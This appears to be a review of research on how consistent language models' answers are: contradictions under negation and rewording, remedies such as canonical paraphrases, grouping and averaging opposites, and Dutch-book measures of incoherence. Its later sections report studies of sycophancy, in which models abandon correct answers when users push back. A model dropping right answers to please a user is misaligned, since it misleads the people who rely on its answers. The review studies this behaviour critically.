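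With an ordinary forecasting prompt, which already asked for reasoning before the answer, GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of the negation pairs and GPT-3.5 on 52.6%. Many of GPT-3.5's violations came from overlooking the word "not", or from reasoning correctly and then reporting the probability of the opposite event. On the test of order over time, GPT-4 had strong violations in 16.0% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 42.0%. The researchers left this test out of the prompting experiments because its answers are quantities rather than probabilities.

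The negation recipe told the model that it was taking a consistency test. It instructed the model to write the opposite question first, consider both questions while reasoning, and make sure that an answer of p to one implied 1 − p for the other. A worked example used the question of whether women would hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. It assigned a probability of about 10% to this and about 90% to the opposite, then answered the original question with 0.1.

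A model's estimates can add up to 100% within each reply and still differ between contexts. It might write 10% and 90% in one context, then start from the opposite question in another, settle on 80% and note that this leaves 20%. The researchers instead expected the method to help because a model that derives each question from the other ends up reasoning about the same pair both times, which should bring its estimates closer together. They warned that this could fail if the model wrote a poor opposite question, or if the order of the two questions affected its reasoning.

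Their other recipe targeted paraphrases. It told the model to reduce the question to a short standard wording, which they called the canonical paraphrase, and to answer that. If the model reduced all four versions to the same wording, it would in effect be answering one question four times.

The table gives the share of cases with strong violations when the researchers set the models' randomness to zero.

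| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, canonical paraphrase | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, canonical paraphrase | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

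Deriving the opposite question reduced strong negation violations, as intended, from 19 pairs to 5 for GPT-4 and from 92 to 65 for GPT-3.5. When the researchers raised the randomness setting to 0.5 and took the median of six answers, the method also lowered GPT-4's violation rate from 8.6% to 4.6% and GPT-3.5's from 58.9% to 36.0%.

The side effects are less certain. GPT-4's paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% at the lower randomness setting but fell from 14.4% to 9.6% at the higher one. The rise suggests that improving consistency on one check can reduce it on another, but it amounts to only five questions out of 104. GPT-4's Bayes violations also rose at one setting and fell at the other, while GPT-3.5 had more paraphrase violations and fewer Bayes violations at both. Fluri and colleagues conclude only that better consistency on one check doesn't necessarily bring better consistency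 in general, which is as much as their figures support.

The canonical paraphrase did not clearly improve results on the check it was designed for. GPT-4's rate went from 12.5% to 14.4% at zero randomness and stayed at 14.4% at the higher setting. The researchers found that the model didn't always reduce the four wordings to the same one, and they suspect that the extra instructions confused it. A proposition has one natural negation but many possible short wordings, so the contexts can more easily differ with this method.

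Each recipe prompt announced the test, gave the steps and replaced the ordinary prompt's worked example about China's carbon emissions. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much the steps achieved on their own, or whether announcing the test would have been enough. It also can't show whether the forecasts became more accurate, since the events had not yet happened. Fluri and colleagues don't claim to have found the best prompts, and they write that they probably missed the right one for paraphrases.

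### Reminding the model what "incorrect" means

A much shorter instruction also reduced contradictions involving negation. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave models a question with several possible answers. In one context they asked which answers were correct, and in another they asked which were incorrect. Each answer should appear in exactly one of the two replies.

One question was to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is no more than 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9 as the answer. When asked for the incorrect answers, it listed 9, 10 and 11. It called 9 both correct and incorrect and, by leaving out 7 and 8, implied that those were correct.

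Ahn and Yin compared the answers a model called correct with those it did not call incorrect. Their score runs from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 100, when they share no answers. GPT-4 averaged 40.0 across three sets of math and science questions. The five open models did worse, averaging from 60.2 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 79.6 for Llama 3 8B. The weaker models sometimes gave no usable answer, which also raised their scores.

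The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they showed the model the reasoning that had led to each possible answer. In the other, they added a sentence to the question about incorrect answers, reminding the model that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones. The reminder states the logical relation between the two questions but includes no instruction to be consistent and no steps to follow.

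Both remedies lowered GPT-4's inconsistency score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, from 38.7 with the original prompts. Ahn and Yin show the reductions in a chart but don't discuss their size. The reductions are unlikely to be noise from the wording, since replacing "correct" with "right" or "appropriate" changed the score by less than 1.5 points, and repeated runs varied even less. But the researchers tested the remedies on only this model and this set of problems.

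Stating the relation probably helped because much of the difficulty was with negation. Across the six models, inconsistency correlated at 0.67 with the error rate on a separate test of understanding negation. This fits the result from Fluri and colleagues, whose method also worked by making the model spell out a negation. Neither experiment shows that stating the relation would help when a model understands both questions but still reaches different conclusions.

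### A recipe that never mentions consistency

Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested a prompting method on newer models and on questions of judgment. Their prompts, in Korean, described decisions a student might face, such as how to share resources or handle an ethical conflict. Before deciding, the model had to sort the information into facts, assumptions and matters of emotion or value. They reasoned that a model might treat a guess as a fact in one run but not in the next, and that labelling the guess as an assumption would prevent this.

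The study covered 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Repeated answers were more alike with the recipe than with an ordinary prompt in 29 of 31 comparisons, including all 12 that used the newer generation of models. The average gain was 1.09 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention. The gain was also large when the researchers made the sampling more random.

Lee and Park tested whether any orderly format would have worked as well. Asking for answers in JSON, a standard data format, did not raise consistency when they compared only the contents of the answers. It had seemed to help because the repeated labels made the texts look more similar than they were. They also tested a recipe with a similar structure but without the three meaningful categories. They attribute about 45% of the improvement to structure and about 55% to the categories.

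These results concern repeat consistency, so they don't show whether the recipe would keep a decision stable if someone reworded the problem. They also don't show that the decisions were better.

### What the 2023 results mean for newer models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the tests of Bartsch or Fluri and their colleagues on the leading models of late 2026. The exact percentages from 2023 should not be applied to those models, because how consistent models are without prompting has changed. The seven models that Potash tested passed nearly every simple check, including the one for negation, without being told to be consistent. A prompt to derive the opposite question would have had almost no errors to correct on those problems.

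However, Potash's problems supplied all the relevant information, and open-ended forecasting is harder. Yuan and colleagues reported in November 2026 that forecasting systems still commonly break elementary rules when asked each question separately. For example, a system may give a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% of the vote than of winning by at least 1%. A recipe could have the system estimate the chances for several margins before answering, but its writer would have to anticipate which related questions matter.

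Better instruction-following might make recipes more reliable than they were in 2023, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will disregard wording when told to. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models rate their own strain while they worked on an impossible task. The ratings fell after the models used a tool presented as restoring their balance, though it did nothing. Szeider then told them to treat such language as cosmetic and to judge only by progress on the task, and the effect persisted in two of the four. The ratings were all given within a single context, so the result bears only indirectly on answers to separate questions.

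The most transferable point from Fluri and colleagues is that fixing one consistency relation may leave others broken. Potash provides better evidence for this than the small shifts in GPT-4's paraphrase results. Potash rescaled each model's probabilities for the possible states of a problem's unknown so that they summed to exactly 1, as they would if the model perfectly obeyed an instruction to follow that rule. The rescaling closed at most about a quarter of the average gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities.

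## Does it help to let a model see and compare its own answers?

A recipe doesn't let a model check its answers from separate conversations against each other, so comparison procedures use a program that runs between the user and the model. The program asks the model several related questions, then either shows the model the questions or answers side by side, or combines the answers itself.

Suppose a model gives rain in Leeds a probability of 0.7 and, in a separate context, gives a dry day 0.6. A program could put both answers into a new prompt and ask the model to reconcile them. If the new answers sum to 1, the model itself has made them consistent. The program could instead average 0.7 with the 0.4 chance of rain implied by the second answer, then report 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for a dry day. Those figures would sum to 1 even if the model's original answers were random.

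| Procedure | What the model sees in one context | What produces the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | One question and several possible answers | The program limits the options and the model chooses |
| Rewording first | One question and the model's own rewordings | The model |
| Grouping | Several related questions | The model |
| Voting | One question | The program, by counting |
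| Averaging opposites | One question | The program, by arithmetic |

### Choosing from a list of answers

Chain of Guidance is a procedure for making answers agree when a question is reworded. To test it, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, took the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, many of which concern popular misconceptions, and had GPT-4 write four rewordings of each. The procedure then has three steps:

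1. The model answers each version of the question separately.
2. The model shortens each answer to a word or two.
3. The program removes duplicates and lists the remaining answers, plus the option "Don't know the correct answer". It shows this list with each version of the question, and the model picks the option that seems most correct.

One of the questions is which part of a chilli pepper is the spiciest. If the model answers "placenta" to four of the five versions and "seeds" to the other, it must then choose between "placenta", "seeds" and "I don't know" for every version. If all five answers had been "placenta", it could have disagreed with itself only by saying that it didn't know.

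Raj and colleagues scored each pair of answers with a classifier that estimates whether one implies the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4's average rose from 48.2 to 90.0 and Llama 2 7B Chat's from 21.8 to 47.8. All nine models tested improved.

Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because the classifier compared freely written answers before the procedure and choices from a shared list afterwards. Raj and colleagues found that the classifier can give low scores to long answers that mean the same thing. The method as they describe it also puts the original answer, which they take to be correct, on the list, but someone with a new question has no such answer to add.

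Chain of Guidance grew out of an earlier method called Ask-to-Choose. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported that Ask-to-Choose improved consistency by up to seven times. That figure comes from Flan-T5 XL, a small Google model whose score for word overlap between its answers rose from 4 to 32.2 out of 100. The increase is about 700% only because the starting score was so low. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rose from 15.6 to 81.3, which is a smaller relative increase but a gain of 66 points instead of 28.

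The other six models became less consistent, as measured by whether their answers implied each other. Ask-to-Choose works only if the model follows the instruction to choose. When Llama 2 13B got the chilli question with a list of options, it wrote a passage about the chemicals that make peppers hot instead of choosing one. The chat version of the same model, which was further trained to follow instructions, improved with Chain of Guidance, from 21.7 to 49.1.

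Greater consistency didn't always mean greater accuracy either. Ask-to-Choose raised text-davinci-003's score for answers implying each other by 49 points. Of two measures of how closely its answers matched the correct ones, one rose by 1.6 points and the other fell by 1.1.

### Rewording the question before answering

*Same Question, Different Answers* uses a simpler procedure that fits in a single reply. Models often got a question right in one wording and wrong in another, so the paper had them write several rewordings of the question, use them to work out what the user wanted, and then give one answer. The model sees several wordings this way, but not the answers that each would have produced.

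They tested seven models on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions. Here are the results for three of them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

The researchers report that six of the seven models improved, because the share of questions they answered correctly rose. In five of those six, the share answered incorrectly rose by more. The main change in GPT-3.5 Turbo was that it guessed more often, and the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o, the only model they count as getting worse, attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of its attempts right.

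The experiment measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether a model that first rewords each question gives the same answer to two users who phrase the same question differently.

### Putting related questions together

The strongest evidence that seeing related questions helps comes from a study of stock market forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, measured in standard deviations: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as a return below 0. In the basic test, the model gave a probability for each event in a separate context.

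Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, which is the Dutch book described earlier. In one especially incoherent set of forecasts, the model gave these probabilities:

- a return from −1 to 0: 0.4000
- a return from 0 to 1: 0.3833
- a return from −1 to 1: 0.8167

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be the sum of theirs, 0.7833. Suppose a trader buys a ticket on each of the first two events and sells one on the third, and each ticket pays £1 if its event happens. The trader spends 78.33p and receives 81.67p. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the trader's tickets wins £1, which covers the £1 owed on the ticket sold. Otherwise, no ticket pays out. Either way the trader keeps 3.34p, a profit of 0.0111 per pound across the three £1 tickets.

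The general measure finds the best set of bets across all 14 events:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the amount bet on it, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The inner minimum is the trader's profit in the worst outcome, and the outer maximum is the largest value of that profit over all possible bets.

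The result is also the smallest amount by which the probabilities must be allowed to change for the whole set to become coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them add up.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts needed adjustments of up to about 0.2 percentage points on average, and Mistral's needed up to about 20. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

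They then tried different prompts on GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change from the basic test | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | Almost eliminated |
| An event and its opposite in one query | Lower |
| Two less closely related events in one query | Higher |
| Counts of past returns in each range supplied | Lower |
| Instructions to count past returns, then use judgment | Much higher |
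| Averaging up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

When all 14 events were in one query, the answers were only about as incoherent as rounding would make them. The program did no arithmetic on the answers and listed the events in random order, so the agreement came from the model. The task is much easier in this form because every event is a combination of the same four ranges. A model can choose four probabilities that sum to 1 and get the other ten by addition. When asked about one event at a time, it has to arrive at the same four numbers in every context.

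Pairing an event with its opposite reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events made it worse, so seeing more than one question was not enough by itself. Pairing opposites resembles the method that Fluri and colleagues tested, except that here the program supplied the opposite question instead of the model having to write it.

The results for past returns suggest that giving a model a procedure may not make its answers consistent. The instructions told the model to count how many of the 60 returns fell in each range, use those proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment. This should have produced the same starting estimates in every context, but the model had to count and adjust afresh each time, and differences at either step could have made the forecasts conflict. Incoherence fell when the program supplied the counts. Andrews and Sarkar did not test which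 step caused the incoherence.

These experiments used the most coherent of the 15 models, so they don't show whether grouping would help Mistral Small 3.2, or how well it would work with many more events. Four ranges give only 14 events, but two stocks with four ranges each have 16 joint outcomes, which can be combined into 65,534 events. No query could list them all, although a user would care about only a few. When the researchers added 16 questions about both stocks to those about each stock alone, still asking them one at a time, the average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire average in the basic test.

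### Averaging and voting

Averaging repeated answers barely helped GPT-OSS-120B because there was little randomness to remove. The model gave the same probability all five times on 95% of the questions. If a model always gives rain a probability of 0.7 and a dry day 0.6, averaging its answers leaves the total at 1.3 instead of 1.

Voting has a similar limit. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the sequences of software tools that AI agents choose when given the same task in different languages. Taking the most common of five sequences raised agreement between languages by about 0.05 in two tests, and agreement between repeated runs in the same language by 0.07 to 0.08. Voting removed some of the randomness, but the agents' choices still depended on the language.

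The program has to combine the answers to two questions to remove a systematic conflict between them. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this on simulations of how opinions spread, in which a language model plays each member of a group. In each round, the model is given a claim, the member's current probability that the claim is true, and the probabilities the member's neighbours gave. It then gives a new probability for that member, which the member and its neighbours see in the next round.

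Imel and Qi presented each situation in two equivalent ways. In one, the claim was that a token in a sealed box was red. The model's current probability was 0.25, and its neighbours' were 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In the other, the claim was that the token was blue, and every probability p became 1 − p. The token had to be red or blue, so the model's two answers should have summed to 1.

The experiments used the small open models Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In 2,304 situations from a running simulation, Qwen's answers summed to 1.18 on average. On 24 simple puzzles like the one about the token, all three models gave answers that did not sum to 1, and the discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary rewording. Averaging 80 answers to each question did not remove the discrepancy.

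Their remedy averages the answer to one question with the complement of the answer to the other:

R = (q₀ + 1 − q₁) / 2,

where q₀ is the probability for the claim and q₁ is the probability for its opposite. The program reports R for the claim and 1 − R for the opposite. For the forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for a dry day, R is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. The two reported numbers always sum to 1 because the program defines them that way. This is consistency by construction, and it says nothing about whether the model recognised that the claims were opposites.

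If the original answers sum to 1 + δ, averaging is guaranteed to lower the mean of their two Brier scores by δ²/4. In the Leeds example δ is 0.3, so the improvement is 0.0225 whether or not it rains. But the averaged answer can still be worse than the better of the two originals. If it rains, the original 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, while the averaged 0.55 has one of 0.2025.

The guarantee also covers only one step. In a simulation, the averaged answer changes what the models read in the next round, which may make their later answers better or worse. Imel and Qi ran groups of eight simulated people for five rounds on six of the puzzles. Each prompt contained a record of the true outcome, so a model that used that record properly would have scored 0. The table gives the final Brier scores, where lower is better.

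| Model | Original claim | Opposite claim | Mean of the two | Mean with a reminder | Averaged opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.115 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.142 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.116 |

Averaging opposites beat the mean of the two separate simulations for every model, so it is a reasonable choice when you can't tell which claim will produce better answers. It beat the better simulation only for Gemma. The reminder, a sentence in the prompt saying that the probabilities of complementary claims sum to one, gave better results than averaging for Qwen and Llama with half as many model calls, but it made Gemma slightly worse. These differences may not hold elsewhere, since the test covered only three small models and six puzzles.

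Paleka and colleagues extended repair by arithmetic to other rules of probability. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, generates questions related to the one it has to answer and gets a forecast for each. It treats the forecasts as market prices and moves them to where a trader exploiting the contradictions would push them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program corrected for, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate.

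### When the answers share a mistake

All of these procedures can produce agreement on a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if a model's answer under greedy decoding is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing. Neither voting nor choosing from a list of the samples can correct such an error.

The shortening step in Ask-to-Choose can pass a mistake along uncorrected. One of the worked examples in its prompt shortens the false statement that people use only 10–20% of their brain capacity to "10–20%". That is a faithful summary, but if a model makes the same mistake in response to every wording, the final list will contain no better answer.

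Voting can even make a model less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the right answer will win a vote among five samples only 32% of the time. If the wrong answers were all different, they would split the vote and the right answer would usually win. How much voting helps therefore depends on how often the wrong answers match.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers match in two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% of the time with it. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions. It also made them rarer, and the share of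 problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7. Overall, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

Asking several different models doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote included weaker models, and a user may not know beforehand which model is best.

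### The conversations a model cannot see

Grouping needs the fewest model calls of these procedures, since one query can replace 14. Averaging opposites doubles the number of calls. Raj and colleagues counted six calls per question for Ask-to-Choose and warned that this could be too many for some uses. Majority voting needs a call for every sample, which meant 40 per question in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

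A more basic obstacle is that someone has to know which questions are related. One person may ask a chatbot whether it will rain in Leeds and another may ask whether it will stay dry, but neither conversation contains the other question. In the basic test, Andrews and Sarkar asked their questions separately to imitate this situation, and they don't expect ordinary users to submit a full list of related events.

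A program can generate the missing question. For either person, it could ask the model about both rain and a dry day, then average the answers. If the model always gives the same answers to the same two prompts, both people will get matching forecasts, even if the program never compares their conversations. With sampling, the forecasts could still differ, because each conversation would draw new answers. Imel and Qi avoided this by computing both reported numbers from one recorded pair of answers.

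In the test of Chain of Guidance, all five versions of a question shared one list of possible answers. In use, each person's question would produce its own rewordings, preliminary answers and list. GPT-4's score of 90.0 is therefore weak evidence of whether two people who word a question differently would get the same answer.

Real conversations also contain irrelevant remarks. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their forecasting prompts, such as one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. A user's uninformed guess of 70% and a statement of optimism about the stock had the worst effects, and incoherence could increase as much as tenfold. Each note accompanied all 14 questions, so the model contradicted itself even though the irrelevant text stayed the same, whereas separate users would add different remarks.

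Training could avoid the need for extra calls when someone asks a question. Raj and colleagues used GPT-4 and Chain of Guidance to produce consistent answers to reworded questions, for about $7 for the TruthfulQA set, and trained smaller models on those answers. On questions held back from training, Llama 3 8B Instruct's consistency score rose from 21.6 to 53.1. The same kind of training without Chain of Guidance raised the score to 50.1, so most of the gain didn't depend on Chain of Guidance.

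## Do models keep to their answers under follow-up questions?

When a user replies in the same conversation, the model can read its earlier answer, so it could stay consistent by repeating it. Models often change their answers anyway, sometimes when the user only asks "Are you sure?"

### Consistency and stubbornness

A model should change its answer when it has a good reason, such as a newer forecast for Leeds or the discovery that it misread the first one. Follow-up consistency allows such changes. "Are you sure?" may be a reason to check an answer, but it isn't a reason to abandon one that the weather report supports.

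The number of times a model changes its answer doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, so researchers often use questions with known answers and check whether each change was from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model's tendency to go along with the user is usually called sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls changes from right to wrong under pressure "regressive sycophancy" and changes from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy", which it does not treat as clear errors.

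*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also varied the reason models were given to change their answers. When a model had answered correctly, the next message suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it had answered incorrectly, the next message supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. In a third condition, the user presented the note's content as an opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

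| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same content as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown evidence. Qwen3 8B gave way to pressure far less often and still used the evidence nearly as often as the others, so a model that resists pressure doesn't necessarily ignore evidence. These are small models, and leading models may behave differently.

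### What a single challenge does

In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, an early test of whether models keep to their answers under follow-up questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that the models there changed 46% of their answers on average when asked only "are you sure?", across ten models and seven tasks.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted the changes in each direction. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate continuation, with "You are wrong!" The table shows how many answers were right at each stage.

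| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (lost 9, gained 10) | 49 (lost 93, gained 11) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (lost 72, gained 6) | 114 (lost 30, gained 11) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (lost 2, gained 7) | 166 (lost 14, gained 11) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (lost 6, gained 12) | 77 (lost 14, gained 18) |

The totals alone would be misleading. Claude's total barely changed after "Are you sure?", but 19 of its answers switched between right and wrong. After "You are wrong!", Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini each corrected 11 answers, but Claude gave up 93 right answers and Gemini gave up 14.

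The models began with different numbers of right answers, so percentages compare them more fairly than counts. After "You are wrong!", Claude gave up 71% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Gemini showed the desired pattern, giving up 8% and correcting 35%. GPT-5.2 did worst with the milder challenge, giving up 54% of its right answers and correcting 9% of its wrong ones.

Saadat and Nemzer's summary score doesn't reflect this distinction. The score is two points when both answers are right and one point when only the first or only the second is. It therefore depends only on how many answers are right before the challenge and how many are right after it. A model that changed ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones would score the same as if it had changed nothing.

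Other studies also find that models lose right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. The imbalance arises partly because a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer. Models may therefore drop wrong answers more readily than these figures suggest, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that users sway models more often when the original answer was wrong.

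A change from wrong to right isn't always well founded either. A model that dropped every challenged answer and guessed again would sometimes guess correctly. Some answers would also change if the user repeated the question without challenging the answer, and Saadat and Nemzer's experiment has no condition that measures this.

### Separating the challenge from chance

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They ran each conversation twice, once with the user's challenge and once with that line deleted, and measured the effect of the challenge as the difference in how often the models changed their answers. The control matters because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers on some of the longer arithmetic problems without being challenged.

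For the main questions, the models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly in each of 240 short moral stories. Some challenges stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the answer without offering a different one. Here are the effects of a fairly confident opinion and a mildly worded dispute on four models, in percentage points.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
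| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's rank under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to its rank under the other, with an average correlation of −0.01. A test that uses only "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor guide to how models respond when a user states a view. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either of these challenges, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's collapse in the earlier study may not apply to Anthropic's later models.

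Huang and Zhang also asked for each verdict 21 times before challenging it, to measure how settled it was. The effect of a challenge was nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers were split fairly evenly than on stories where all 21 agreed. This makes sense if each answer is drawn from a distribution, since a small shift in an even distribution can change which answer is more likely. But the opposite opinion still moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on stories where its answers had been unanimous.

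The researchers then used arithmetic problems, so they could check whether a changed answer was right. The model had to track two counters over several rounds and say whether one passed a threshold. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the problem. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for most of the polite challenges, and at least 85% of those reworked answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without visible working, and after an opposing opinion it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

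A model can also be more likely to keep its first answer when that answer shows the working. When Huang and Zhang put a full, correct derivation into Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answer, challenges moved the model by 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the answer gave just the result. A flawed derivation also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer when the user disputed it. On a fresh set of problems, it was unclear whether a correct derivation helped. Nine of the eleven models ran with no visible reasoning before their replies, so these results may not hold for the same models with reasoning switched on.

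### Pressure over many turns

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that repeated one challenge for nine turns after the model's first answer. The challenge was "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", each used in separate conversations. In a shorter version with five follow-ups, each challenge included a rewording of the question, introduced by "Think about it this way". The table gives accuracy on the first turn and on the later turn where it was lowest.

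| Model and follow-up | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, challenge only | 30.3% → 24.6% | 31.6% → 26.8% | 31.5% → 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, challenge only | 40.7% → 30.1% | 41.4% → 36.4% | 41.0% → 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, challenge and rewording | 81.6% → 72.5% | 81.2% → 71.5% | 80.4% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, challenge and rewording | 88.6% → 86.1% | 88.8% → 86.3% | 89.5% → 84.1% |

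The first three rows use mathematics problems and the last uses general knowledge questions. Choosing the worst turn makes the drops in accuracy look somewhat larger than they are on a typical turn. Still, when He and colleagues repeated the question to Gemini 1.5 Flash nine times without challenging its answer, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the drops.

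The experiment can't show what rewording does by itself, because every reworded question came with a challenge. Rewording may have helped. He and colleagues estimated that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the mathematics problems would eventually fall by about 12 points with challenges alone, but by only 4 if each challenge included a reworded question. Restating the problem may prompt the model to work on it again instead of reacting only to the objection.

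These long-run estimates come from a simple model of how answers change. If a is the share of answers that are right on one turn, the share on the next turn is

(1 − l)a + g(1 − a),

where l is the fraction of right answers lost each turn and g is the fraction of wrong answers corrected. Suppose a model loses 10% of its right answers each turn and corrects 5% of its wrong ones. An accuracy of 80% falls to 73% after one turn and keeps falling towards g/(l + g), which is one third.

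That limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts below it will improve. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% accuracy and gained about 2 percentage points under each challenge. He and colleagues suggest that it was switching at random from wrong guesses to right ones. An increase in accuracy after a challenge is therefore weak evidence that a model can find its own mistakes.

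Reasoning models keep to their answers better on average, but they vary widely. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine of them 700 multiple-choice questions and followed up each right answer with eight different challenges in random order. GPT-5.1 kept its right answer through all eight rounds in 94% of conversations, GPT-5.2 in 87%, DeepSeek-R1 in 60% and Claude 4.5 in 48%.

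Most of Claude's changes were temporary. In 175 of the 347 conversations where it wavered, it went wrong once and later returned to the right answer. In another 94 it went back and forth at least three times. Someone who read only the last answer would miss much of this inconsistency.

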